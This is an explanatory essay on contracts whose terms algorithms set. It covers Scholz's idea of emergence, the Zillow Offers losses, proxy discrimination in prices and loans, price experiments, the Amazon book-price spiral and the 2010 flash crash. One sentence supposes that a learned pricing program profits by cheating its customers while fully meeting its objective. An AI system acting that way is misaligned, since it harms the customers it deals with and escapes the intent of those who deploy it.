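# Algorithms that set contract terms, and what their creators cannot foresee

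## Contracts whose terms are set by an algorithm

An algorithmic contract is one in which an algorithm, not a person, determined at least one of the terms or whether to enter the contract at all. Airlines sell seats and investment banks trade shares this way. In *Algorithmic Contracts*, the legal scholar Lauren Henry Scholz (2017) named these agreements and argued that they carry a distinct danger. The algorithm can produce results that its creator (the person or firm that designed or trained it) could not have foreseen, which she calls emergence. The company answerable for the algorithm then does not know how it works and cannot predict its behaviour. Scholz considers this knowledge gap potentially hazardous to the company, to those who contract with it and to society at large.

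The party bound by the contract may not be the algorithm's creator. A hotel, for example, may license its pricing software from a specialist firm. The hotel is then the deployer, the party on whose behalf the algorithm contracts, and the guest is the counterparty. Scholz mostly treats creator and deployer as one. That fits a bank that writes its own trading programs better than it fits the hotel, which probably knows even less about the software than the firm that built it.

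Scholz worries about the company, its counterparty and society for different reasons. The company may be bound by a deal it would never have made. For the counterparty, Ertman's (2017) review of the article, *Smart Rules for Smart Contracts*, identified the risk that a bank will treat the same deal as a binding contract or as something outside its control, whichever is convenient. The harm to society is less obvious. Scholz sees ordinary contracts as evidence of what people value. Someone who pays 1,000 for a house, for example, may be paying for brick walls or for the hiking nearby. When software does the valuing, the contract no longer records what anybody consciously preferred.

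Algorithmic contracts are easy to confuse with smart contracts, which are computer programs that carry out an arrangement that may or may not have legal force. *Toward a Consumer Contract Law for an Algorithmic Age* (Scholz, 2018) describes an algorithmic contract as a legally enforceable agreement that an algorithm helped to form. A program that pays the interest on a bond on the due dates, but does not set the rate, is a smart contract and not an algorithmic one.

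### From output to obligation

One of Scholz's examples is a flight from New York to Atlanta in June. The airline's software sets a price, say $240, based on how close the departure date is, whether Atlanta is hosting a major event, how many flights serve the route and how far apart the cities are. The website then displays that price. On her account this is an offer, a statement of terms that the other side can turn into a contract by agreeing to them. (Some legal systems treat the display as an invitation and the traveller's booking as the offer, which changes little here.) The traveller accepts by clicking. Each side also gives something in exchange, the traveller money and the airline carriage, which lawyers call consideration.

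No employee of the airline has seen the $240 price, but the airline must still fly the passenger for that amount. Courts judge assent by what the airline's conduct would lead a reasonable person to believe it had agreed to, not by what its staff privately thought.

Scholz doubts that this objective standard settles the harder cases. She argues that the outward conduct has to show an intention to accept particular terms, and that a general intention to make a deal is not enough. A firm that releases a trading program with an instruction amounting to "do this if it is in my business interest" has shown only the general intention. People are also bound by long forms they sign without reading, but Scholz distinguishes those cases because the signer could have read the terms. When a sufficiently complex algorithm does the contracting, there is no such text to read, since neither side knows at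 the outset what the algorithm will agree to. She concluded that many of these contracts were probably unenforceable under the doctrine of the time, and proposed making them enforceable by treating the algorithm as a kind of agent of the company.

Casey and Niblett (2017) read a draft of Scholz's argument and emphatically rejected part of it in *Self-Driving Contracts*. If two parties agree that software will fill in a term later, they wrote, the result is no less enforceable than a vague standard that a judge later makes precise, or an unread clause in a hundred-page contract. They disagree with Scholz less than this suggests, because her published article also treats filled-in terms as a fairly easy case and compares them to an agreement to pay the market price on a given date. Her serious doubt is about algorithms that decide whether to contract and with whom, and the comparison with a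 judge completing an existing agreement does not apply to those.

### Tools, agents and boxes

Scholz sorts algorithmic contracts by the role of the algorithm, by its task and by how far people can understand it.

An algorithm's role may be that of a mere tool or an artificial agent. A spreadsheet that helps a manager work out what to bid is a mere tool. An algorithm becomes an agent, in her sense, when a company delegates to it decisions that change the company's legal position. She finds an early recognition of this difference in a 1992 US federal court decision about an algorithm that weighed various factors and directly determined a motor carrier's safety rating. Calling an algorithm an agent does not imply that it is a person, and she says her analysis does not require it to be one.

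An algorithm can fill gaps in a contract or negotiate one. A gap-filler supplies a term that the parties have left open. Car insurance is the clearest existing case. Casey and Niblett describe policies under which a device in the car records the customer's speed, distance, braking and time of driving, and software adjusts the premium to match. In 2017 these schemes changed only future prices and let the driver opt out. In a fuller version, the parties would agree only on broad objectives, and software would turn these into specific duties as circumstances change. A negotiator works before there is a contract, choosing which terms to offer or accept, or which company to deal with. The main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell financial products within milliseconds.

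Online prices do not fit this scheme well. Scholz counts the airline fare as gap-filling, although the software runs before the traveller agrees to the contract, and in her 2017 abstract she describes gap-fillers as running after the contract is formed. By 2018 she had widened the category to algorithms that run before or after formation. It may be more useful to ask who has seen the term when the contract becomes binding. The traveller has seen the fare, but nobody at the airline has. Neither the driver nor the insurer has seen next year's premium, and in a trade between two programs, no person on either side has seen the terms.

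Her last distinction, which she applies to negotiators, is between clear-box algorithms, whose logic people can decipher, and black-box algorithms, whose procedure people can't understand before the program runs and often can't understand afterwards. A company that uses a clear box can anticipate a reasonably firm range of outcomes, so its use of the program may be enough to show assent. She writes that black boxes, by definition, behave in ways the company cannot anticipate.

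That definition combines understanding an algorithm with predicting its output, though either is possible without the other. A programmer may understand every line of a program and still have to run it to learn its output for a complicated input. A firm that has observed a model for years may forecast its average behaviour rather well without being able to understand how it works.

### Where the rule comes from

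An algorithm is a list of steps, most of them of the form "if this, then that". Casey and Niblett point out that every contract is an algorithm in this sense, even if no computer is involved, and they avoid the term "algorithmic contract" for that reason. How well people can foresee what an algorithm will do depends on who wrote its steps. An airline could have a programmer write "if fewer than ten seats remain, raise the fare by a fifth". Anyone who reads that rule knows roughly what it will do, though it might be a bad rule.

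With a learning algorithm, the programmer instead writes an objective, which is a quantity the system should make as large or as small as possible, and a procedure for adjusting the system towards it. Running that procedure on data or experience is called training. Training produces a learned rule, which determines outputs from circumstances and which no programmer wrote down. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, explains that this approach is attractive in practice because users can set goals and train a system to meet them, which is quicker than writing separate code for every behaviour.

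A small calculation shows how this looks for a fare. Let *p* be the fare, *c* the cost of carrying one more passenger, and *q*(*p*, *x*) the estimated chance that a customer in circumstances *x* buys at that fare. The software selects the *p* that maximises expected profit:

(*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*, *x*)

Suppose the cost is $60 and only two fares are available. The model estimates a 50% chance of a sale at $200, for an expected profit of $70, and a 30% chance at $300, for an expected profit of $72, so the algorithm offers $300. If the second estimate falls from 30% to 29%, the expected profit at $300 drops to $69.60 and the algorithm offers $200. The programmer wrote the formula and fully understands it, but the function *q* comes from past sales records and may depend on hundreds of details. A change of one percentage point in its estimate is enough to move the price by $100.

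A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, and a learned rule can be deterministic once training has stopped. Even then, its creator may have no idea what the output will be for an input that nobody has tried.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions. Such a pricing program tries a price, records the profit, and revises its estimate of how good that price is in that situation. Occasionally it tries something else in case that works better. The estimates can include later profits as well as immediate ones, so the program may settle on an action that loses money today because higher profits tended to follow it in training. People usually call a linked course of actions like this a strategy, but the creator specified only the profit.

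Language-model agents are the newest kind of algorithm to set contract terms. A large language model learns to continue text by training on a large body of writing, and further training makes it follow instructions. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes systems that plan and execute complex tasks with limited human involvement. The deployer of such an agent may type only a sentence about getting a good price, and everything else about how the agent bargains comes from training that was not designed for any particular bargain. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns against modelling these systems simply as human traders, because there is too little evidence about how they behave and recent work has cast doubt on whether language models have stable preferences that anyone can steer.

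### Three senses of "unforeseen"

Scholz took the word "emergence" from Ryan Calo, who gives it a more positive meaning than she does. He defines it as "unpredictably useful behavior" and reports that many roboticists regard it as a gold standard. He draws on the writer Steven Johnson's account of how simple low-level rules can add up to sophisticated results, as when ants accomplish complex tasks. One of his commercial examples is Gillette, which reportedly fed parameters into a program called a "Creativity Machine" and got a patentable improvement to a toothbrush. He prefers "emergence" to "autonomy" because "autonomy" suggests that a machine decides things, and he sees little gain in pretending that it has intentions.

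Soon afterwards, the definition no longer required usefulness. Jack Balkin's reply to Calo, *The Path of Robotics Law*, applied "emergent" to systems whose actions may not be predictable or constrained by human expectations about proper behaviour. Scholz uses the term similarly widely. The word therefore covers both what creators hope to get and what they fear, so it helps to ask in each case exactly what nobody foresaw. It may be a single output that nobody predicted, a strategy that nobody intended, or a collective outcome that nobody controls.

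Scholz's main illustration of emergent behaviour is a stock-picking algorithm at a financial institution. An analyst programs it to achieve certain goals, and the institution cannot predict which stocks it will pick. This shows only that nobody predicted particular outputs. The institution wants that unpredictability, because it would have no reason to run the program if the analyst could name the picks beforehand. Scholz herself describes the purpose of such algorithms as finding advantageous exchanges that no human analyst could have thought of. An output can even be unpredictable without any learning. Calo mentions a bot by the artist Darius Kazemi that buys items from Amazon at random. Nobody can predict what it will buy, but its method is easy to understand, and a spending limit would cap the loss.

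An algorithm's creator can still understand the risk well without being able to predict any single output, just as an insurer cannot tell which customers will crash but can estimate how many will. The exception is when a contract is so large, or a price so unrestricted, that one bad output is enough to cause the damage.

When a system arrives at a strategy nobody intended, it repeats the same unwanted conduct across thousands of contracts. The conduct may well raise profits, so the deployer would not notice a problem from its accounts. Scholz is concerned that algorithms could choose strategies that amount to fraud or illegal discrimination, which she lists separately from emergence. Her evidence for this is weaker than her evidence for unpredictable outputs. She cites Gregory Scopino, formerly of the US futures regulator, on plainly illegal trading practices that algorithms routinely carry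 out and that the regulator cannot prosecute because the law requires proof of intent or recklessness. This is a gap in enforcement, but it does not show that the algorithms arrived at the practices unaided, since a firm could have programmed them in and used the algorithm to hide its intent.

Each firm may understand its own algorithm perfectly and still be unable to predict or control what happens when the algorithms trade with one another, as in the flash crash of May 2010, with which Scholz opens her article. Her account of why this is dangerous is among the strongest parts of the article. A business that is unsure what its algorithm will do can manage the risk internally, but when algorithms transfer rights between businesses, the risk falls outside any one business's domain and no one keeps track of it. Most of the harms she fears for society at large come from these interactions and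 have little to do with stock-picking.

All three differ from a plain malfunction, in which a program departs from what its creator specified, for example because a price list has a misplaced decimal point or a data feed has stopped updating. The creator did not foresee the result, but could have found the fault by checking the program against the intention behind it. By that test, one of Scholz's central examples, The DAO, looks misclassified. The DAO was an investment fund made of code on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger that also runs programs. It launched in 2016 with $150 million, and an attacker soon exploited weaknesses in the code to drain $50 million. Scholz treats organisations of this type as the clearest case of the black box. But people had written The DAO's rules line by line, and the rules ran as written. They had overlooked what the rules permitted, which is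 an old kind of drafting mistake. Ethereum's users disagreed over whether the withdrawal was a valid execution of the contract or an abuse of it, and the currency split in two as a result.

When a program learns its rule, its behaviour is harder to check because there is no written rule to compare it with. It can only be compared with the program's objective, and a pricing program that learns to profit by cheating its customers fully meets that objective.

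## How one learning algorithm arrives at terms nobody chose

A firm that buys houses could let software set its offers. Its programmers collect records of past sales, each with the details of a house, *x* (size, age, location and so on), and the price it fetched, *y*. They choose a type of formula, *f*, that turns the details into a predicted price, and they give it an objective. A common one is to make the total of the squared errors over all the recorded sales as small as possible:

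Σ (*y* − *f*(*x*))²

Training adjusts *f* until the total stops falling. The firm then enters the details of a house it has never seen, subtracts its costs and a profit margin from the prediction, and sends the owner the result as an offer. If the owner signs, a number that no employee chose becomes the price in a binding contract.

The terms this process produces can surprise the people who built it, even without a rival algorithm or a malfunction. They judged *f* by its accuracy on past sales, but the firm makes or loses money only on the houses whose owners accept its offers. The details in *x* may also carry information about the owners that the programmers never meant to use.

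### Owners decide which errors become contracts

Suppose each offer equals the true value of the house plus an error of −$20,000, $0 or +$20,000, all equally likely. The average error is zero, so the model would pass a test on a representative sample of houses. But owners accept only offers at or above the true value, so the firm buys only when the error is $0 or +$20,000, and it overpays by $10,000 on average.

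Economists call this adverse selection. A related effect in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it. In both cases, other people's choices make a purchase more likely when the buyer has overestimated the value.

A few variations on the example show what makes the loss larger or smaller.

| The firm's offers | Share of owners who accept | Average overpayment per house bought |
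|---|---|---|
| Errors of −$20,000, $0 or +$20,000 | two thirds | $10,000 |
| Errors of −$40,000, $0 or +$40,000 | two thirds | $20,000 |
| Original errors, with $20,000 added to every offer | all | $20,000 |
| Original errors, with $20,000 taken off every offer | one third | $0 |

Doubling the size of the errors doubles the overpayment, even though the errors still average zero. The firm can remove the loss by lowering all its offers, but then it buys half as many houses. A firm that has promised its investors rapid growth will find that hard to accept.

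The example's assumption that owners know exactly what their houses are worth is too strong. If owners accepted offers at random, the errors would cancel out and the firm would lose nothing. Real owners fall between these two cases. They may know about a damp cellar missing from the records, or have a better offer from another buyer.

Anyone who considers who will accept the firm's offers can foresee this overpayment without understanding how the model works. But a creator who checks only the average error in testing will miss it, because the test includes all the houses the firm would never have bought.

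### Zillow Offers

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, tried this business on a large scale. In 2018 it began buying houses for cash, renovating them and reselling them under the name Zillow Offers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022), which relies on the complaint of shareholders who later sued, describes in detail how Zillow reached an offer.

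An owner would look up the Zestimate, Zillow's automatic estimate of a home's current value, and ask for an offer. A pricing expert then adjusted the estimate. Other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time, and Zillow used these predictions to calculate its offer. In February 2021 the company began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, which took the pricing expert out of that step. In June it announced a new version of the Zestimate that would react faster to the market and used a neural network, a kind of formula with many numbers that are adjusted during training.

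The offer therefore depended on estimates of what the house was worth at the time and what it would be worth when Zillow resold it. On its third-quarter earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) told investors that it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to keep its result on each home within 2 percentage points of break-even. In the second quarter of 2021, its result was 5.76 points above break-even, mostly because prices had risen. By November, it expected a loss of 5 to 7 points.

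In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow Group's *Reported Consolidated Results* shows that its inventory grew from $0.49 billion at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, saying it had bought homes during the quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down averaged roughly $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes it bought in those three months. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet finished buying. Those homes were already under contract, so it was still completing the purchases at the agreed prices despite closing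 the business.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He was describing uncertainty about the housing market, not about how the software worked. Fortune (2021) pointed out that companies often train such algorithms on historical data, which may be a poor guide to future prices, and that Zillow seemed to have bought most heavily just as the number of sales peaked.

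Forecasts of this kind can also be wrong for many houses at once. In the worked example, the error on each house is independent of the others, so a firm that buys thousands of houses can predict its average loss quite well. But a forecast that misses a slowdown in the whole market is too high for nearly every house, and buying more houses increases the loss. An insurer that can estimate how many customers will crash has the same problem if a single storm damages all their cars.

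Owners probably added to the loss by tending to accept offers that were too high and refuse those that were too low. Zillow told investors that its error rate was far more volatile than it had expected, and with this kind of selection, larger errors cost a buyer money even when they average zero. But the company did not publish the errors on the offers that owners refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the overpayment came from selection and how much came from forecasts that were too high across the board.

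### Did managers raise the bids?

The shareholders alleged instead that Zillow missed its purchasing targets early in 2021 and concluded that its models were underestimating the rise in house prices. Managers then started "Project Ketchup", a drive to catch up with competitors, and added "overlays" to the prices that the algorithm and the analysts had produced. By their account, Zillow's offers were too high because people had overruled the software.

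Some evidence supports this. The court's 2022 order puts the alleged increases at an average of 400 to 800 basis points across all markets between about June and August 2021. A 2024 order, which Zillow reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition, puts them at up to seven percent. According to the complaint, purchases more than doubled in a single quarter after the overlays began. Bloomberg's *Zillow’s zeal to outbid for homes backfires in flipping fumble* reported in 2021 that the company had changed its algorithms to make higher offers and won so many houses that it had to stop bidding.

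The judge who wrote the 2024 order noticed that Zillow had disclosed an average overpayment of 5 to 7%, about the same size as the overlays. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the percentage appears to be the 500 to 700 basis points that Zillow expected to lose per home. Zillow's chief operating officer had told investors that its result per home also depended on changes in house prices, holding costs, selling costs and renovation, so an overlay is only one possible cause of the loss.

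The swing from a gain of 576 basis points to a loss of 500 to 700 is about 11 to 13 percentage points. Overlays of 4 to 8 points would explain roughly a third to three quarters of it. Slower price growth and the backlog of unsold houses would have to explain the rest. The shareholders blamed management for the backlog too, because Zillow had allegedly offered its contractors less money for more renovation work until many of them refused it.

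No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The judge had to assume they were when issuing the 2022 order, and the later rulings concerned only whether the shareholders could sue as a group. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud. In a filing quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*, they described the venture as a business decision that did not work out and whose risks the company had disclosed. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, and about three weeks later Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If a judge approves the settlement, there will be no trial to establish what happened.

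The two explanations are more compatible than the lawsuit made them look. If managers did add overlays, they did so because they thought the algorithm was too slow to follow a rising market. The correction might have been about right if prices had kept rising at the same pace. Because they didn't, the correction would have been wrong, and selection would have made it worse. In the worked example, adding $20,000 to every offer doubles the average overpayment and brings in the owners who would have refused, so the total loss triples.

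The closure also had a cause that a better model would not have removed. In a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company said that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, and that reaching it would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile. Zillow Group then lost less in the final quarter of 2021 than it had predicted in November, so its forecasts had been wrong in that direction too.

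Zillow Offers is therefore a poor example of emergence as Scholz describes it, in which software finds a strategy that nobody could have imagined. The company relied on forecasts that were not accurate enough for the amount of money it committed, and its managers may have raised the prices themselves. The case is much better evidence for her narrower point that a company can bind itself to thousands of prices before it learns that they are bad.

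### Prices that differ between groups the model never saw

The terms may also surprise customers. The law restricts decisions based on protected attributes such as race, and programmers often leave such attributes out of a pricing model, but the prices can still differ by race.

A hypothetical city has two districts of equal population. Members of group A make up 80% of the north and 20% of the south, and the rest belong to group B. From its sales records, a model learns that the most profitable price for a product is $120 in the north and $100 in the south, perhaps because the north has fewer shops. Everyone within a district pays the same price, but members of group A pay 0.8 × $120 + 0.2 × $100 = $116 on average, while members of group B pay $104.

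The district is a proxy here, a piece of data that stands in for another. Deleting it from the records may not help, because the delivery distance or the time of the order can carry much of the same information. The firm may also be unable to see the $12 difference, because measuring it requires knowing which customers belong to which group. A firm that avoids collecting such data out of caution makes its own prices harder to check.

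The Princeton Review, a US company that prepares students for entrance exams, asked visitors to its website for their postcode before quoting a price for online tutoring. *The Tiger Mom Tax* (2015), by Julia Angwin, Surya Mattu and Jeff Larson of ProPublica, compared the company's quotes across the country with census data. The same package cost between $6,600 and $8,400 depending on the postcode, and Asian customers were about 1.8 times as likely as others to face one of the higher prices. The company said its prices reflected its costs and the competition in each area.

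Even if that reply is entirely true, the difference still exists. ProPublica established that pricing by place can amount to pricing by ethnicity without anybody entering ethnicity into the system. But the case doesn't show that a learning algorithm was responsible, because a manager could have drawn the price regions by hand.

Ride-hailing is closer to the kind of pricing Scholz had in mind, because the companies' software calculates a fare for each trip. Chicago requires these companies to publish anonymised trip records. Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan combined about 100 million of these records with neighbourhood census data in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (2021). Fares were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, more poverty, younger residents and more highly educated residents.

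Pandey and Caliskan reported the size of these differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. It was 0.69 for age, 0.32 for ethnicity, 0.28 for poverty and 0.24 for education. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so only the age difference was larger than medium. Fares rose with education as well as poverty, so the software was probably not singling out disadvantaged people. Differences in when and where people order rides seem a likelier cause. The records describe neighbourhoods, not passengers, so they can't show that a Black passenger and a white passenger would get different fares for the same trip.

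Loans allow a cleaner test, because researchers can sometimes rule out the most obvious innocent explanation, that some borrowers are riskier. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Robert Bartlett and colleagues studied US mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take over the risk of default in return for a fee. The fee depends on a published grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the value of the house. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, so any difference in their interest rates must have another cause.

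Their 2019 working paper reported that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a house, and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $240 a year. Lenders that took applications by algorithm also charged minority borrowers more, but the gap was about 40% smaller than at lenders who dealt with customers face to face. That smaller gap became a popular argument in favour of algorithms. In the version published in 2022, however, the gap at the algorithmic lenders was similar to the gap elsewhere for these guaranteed loans, and smaller only for some loans insured by another federal agency.

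Removing race and its proxies from a model may not stop it from widening the gap between racial groups either. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage records to compare a traditional statistical model of default with machine-learning models. The newer models predicted default better overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from the change. A flexible model might produce this result by inferring borrowers' race from other data, or by fitting the relation between income, debt and default more closely, which helps some borrowers and hurts others. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the effect to the closer fit, which does not require the model to infer race.

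### Random price tests and learned targeting

Two shoppers may pay different prices for the same item because the seller is running an experiment, though the one who paid more may suspect that an algorithm has profiled them. In a randomised price test, the seller shows customers randomly chosen prices and observes who buys. With learned targeting, a model sets each customer's price using what the seller knows about them.

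The best-known recent example of such tests was run by the grocery delivery company Instacart. In December 2025 the advocacy groups Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation in which 437 volunteers in four US cities put the same items from the same store into their online baskets at the same time. About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. The highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest, and the totals for identical baskets differed by about 7% on average. Instacart replied that the prices were random and did not depend on personal data. Later that month it announced it would end these tests.

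If Instacart's account is right, its shoppers paid unpredictable prices, but the company could state exactly how it assigned them. A random test should also treat groups alike on average, because it doesn't use any information that could stand in for group membership. The volunteers' baskets aren't enough to check the account, because finding a link between prices and personal characteristics would take many more shoppers and information about each of them.

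Besides producing prices, random tests supply ideal training data for targeting. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, describes this process at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. The company first offered randomly chosen prices to new business customers. Dubé and Misra used the results to train a model that predicted how each type of customer would respond to each price, and then tested the model's personalised prices on further customers.

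Most of the gain in profit came from learning that the old price was too low for nearly everyone. The best single price would have raised expected profit by 55%, and personalised prices added another 19%. Customers as a group were worse off under personalised prices, but more than 60% of them were better off than under the best single price. Personalisation lowered the price for the many customers who were likely to leave and raised it for the few who were not. These prices followed from the algorithm's objective, although nobody at the company had decided which customers should pay more.

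There is less evidence on how widely sellers use personal data to set prices. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published early findings from a study of companies that supply pricing tools. The suppliers they examined had at least 250 clients, and their tools could draw on a customer's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The staff did not measure how often the tools led two customers to pay different prices.

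New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires a business that sets a price with an algorithm using a customer's personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" near the price. The National Retail Federation argued that the state was forcing its members to make a misleading statement, violating their freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the challenge in October 2025, and the law came into force on 10 November. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The law exempts insurers, many financial firms, and ride-hailing fares that use location only to calculate a trip's distance and duration.

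The law applies to targeted prices but not to purely random tests, so it would not have required a notice on Instacart's prices if the company's description of them is correct. When the law does apply, customers learn from the notice that the seller used their data, but not which data it used or whether they are paying more or less than others. A seller that relies on a learned model might itself have trouble saying which data it used.

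## How simple algorithms produce extreme prices when they react to each other

The house offers and loan rates described so far came from models fitted to large amounts of data. Prices can also go badly wrong under fixed rules short enough for anyone to read and understand.

### The $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011 two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book from 1992. The biologist Michael Eisen heard about the listings from a researcher in his lab who wanted a copy. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) quotes the prices he found. Used copies started at $35.54, and the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, plus $3.99 for shipping.

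Eisen checked the prices every day and worked out both rules. *Amazon's $24m book* (Braverman, 2011) quotes his explanation. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. This account matches the first prices Eisen saw, since the higher is 1.270589 times the lower.

Anyone can calculate the later prices from there. At its next update, profnath moves to 0.9983 × $2,198,178, or about $2.19 million. Then bordeebook moves to 1.270589 times that, about $2.79 million. Each round multiplies the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so ten rounds multiply them by about 10.8. Ten rounds after Eisen's first observation, bordeebook's price should have been about $23.7 million. It actually peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*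 (2011), profnath then noticed and lowered its price. Druett (2011) suspects that joke reviews on the book's page had drawn attention to it.

Each rule makes sense on its own. The first keeps profnath slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's to fill any order, so it needed a price high enough to cover the purchase. He inferred these motives, though he could check the arithmetic against the prices.

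### When prices explode

Call one seller's factor *a* and the other's *b*. If both sellers keep to their rules, a starting price *P* becomes the following after *n* rounds:

*P* × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ

The price grows without limit if *a* × *b* is greater than one, shrinks towards zero if the product is less than one, and stays steady if it is exactly one. The first row below uses the booksellers' factors, and the other rows use invented ones.

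| First seller's factor | Second seller's factor | Product | A $100 price after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.2706 | 1.268 | $1,078 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.08 | $216 |
| 0.9983 | 0.9983 | 0.997 | $97 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.945 | $57 |

At the booksellers' rate, prices double about every three rounds. Starting from $35.54, they would take 57 rounds to pass the peak that Eisen recorded, which is less than two months at one round a day.

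Profnath's factor of 0.9983 is safe against a rival who also undercuts, but prices spiral upward if the rival adds more than about 0.17%. Profnath therefore couldn't have known from its own rule that anything was wrong. The other seller's factor of 1.27 is safe only against a rival who undercuts by more than 21%, and few sellers cut that deeply. That seller could have found the problem with a little thought about how profnath might respond. The spiral was emergent in the sense that neither seller specified it or could derive it from its own program. Anyone who knew both rules could easily have foreseen it, and a maximum price in either program would have stopped it.

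The spiral probably cost the sellers nothing, because customers had little reason to accept either offer while used copies cost $35.54. A downward spiral is more dangerous for a seller, since customers gladly accept prices that are far too low. As with Zillow's offers, a pricing error becomes a contract only when the other side accepts the offer.

### How the flash crash unfolded

On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Here too simple rules reacted to each other, but this time the extreme prices became the terms of actual contracts. That September, the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report.

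Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis. They were paying more for protection against a Greek default, and at about 1 p.m. in New York the euro began to fall sharply. Prices were swinging more than usual, and fewer orders were waiting in the market to absorb a large sale.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used an algorithm whose main instruction was to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The instruction set no minimum price or duration for the sales.

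Tying sales to volume is meant to keep a large seller from swamping the market, on the assumption that heavy trading means many willing buyers. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the algorithm's sales target for the next minute is about 900. If the buyers then resell those contracts to one another and volume triples, the target rises to about 2,700, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep the contracts.

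High-frequency traders were among the first buyers of the E-mini contracts. They do not usually hold large positions for long, and they soon began trading contracts back and forth with each other. According to the SEC, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., about half of all E-mini trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

Other buyers carried the fall into the stock market. When the futures became cheaper than the shares they track, they bought the futures and sold the shares, or sold exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a single share). This ordinary trade profits from the price difference and normally keeps the two markets in line. That afternoon, it meant one company's sale of futures also pushed down the prices of shares the company wasn't selling.

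By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. The algorithm kept selling during the recovery and finished at about 2:51 p.m.

The mutual fund company had some reason to think its instruction was safe. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported that this trader and others had carried out hedges of a similar size before. Leaving out a minimum price was careless, but the consequences depended on how many buyers there were that afternoon and what their programs did with the contracts.

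### Shares for a penny

Prices of individual shares were most extreme after the futures had begun to recover. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that Procter & Gamble fell by about 36% and 3M by about 18%. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at around $42, briefly sold for a penny, according to Fortune's *Fast trading firm hit with big fine* (2010). Other trades went through at $100,000 a share.

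A share can sell for a penny when a seller will accept any price and the buyer offers almost nothing. Many of the sellers had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a share falls to a certain price. Once the share reaches that price, the order often becomes a market order, which sells at the best price available. It guarantees only an attempt to sell at whatever price the market then offers, so an investor who sets a $38 trigger on a $42 share may get much less than the roughly $38 they probably expect.

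Stub quotes were on the other side of these trades. Some trading firms had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. A firm that didn't want to trade could comply by offering to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000, on the assumption that nobody would accept. When the serious offers disappeared, the stub quotes were the best ones left, and the exchanges' computers matched them with the market orders. The resulting contracts had terms that neither side had seriously intended, even though every program had followed its instructions.

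About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price, according to the CFTC and SEC. But between 2:40 and 3 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 price.

### Who lost when trades were cancelled

The exchanges cancelled trades priced at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price as clearly erroneous, and let trades closer to that price stand. They cancelled trades in 326 securities, 227 of which were exchange-traded funds (SEC and CFTC slides, 2010).

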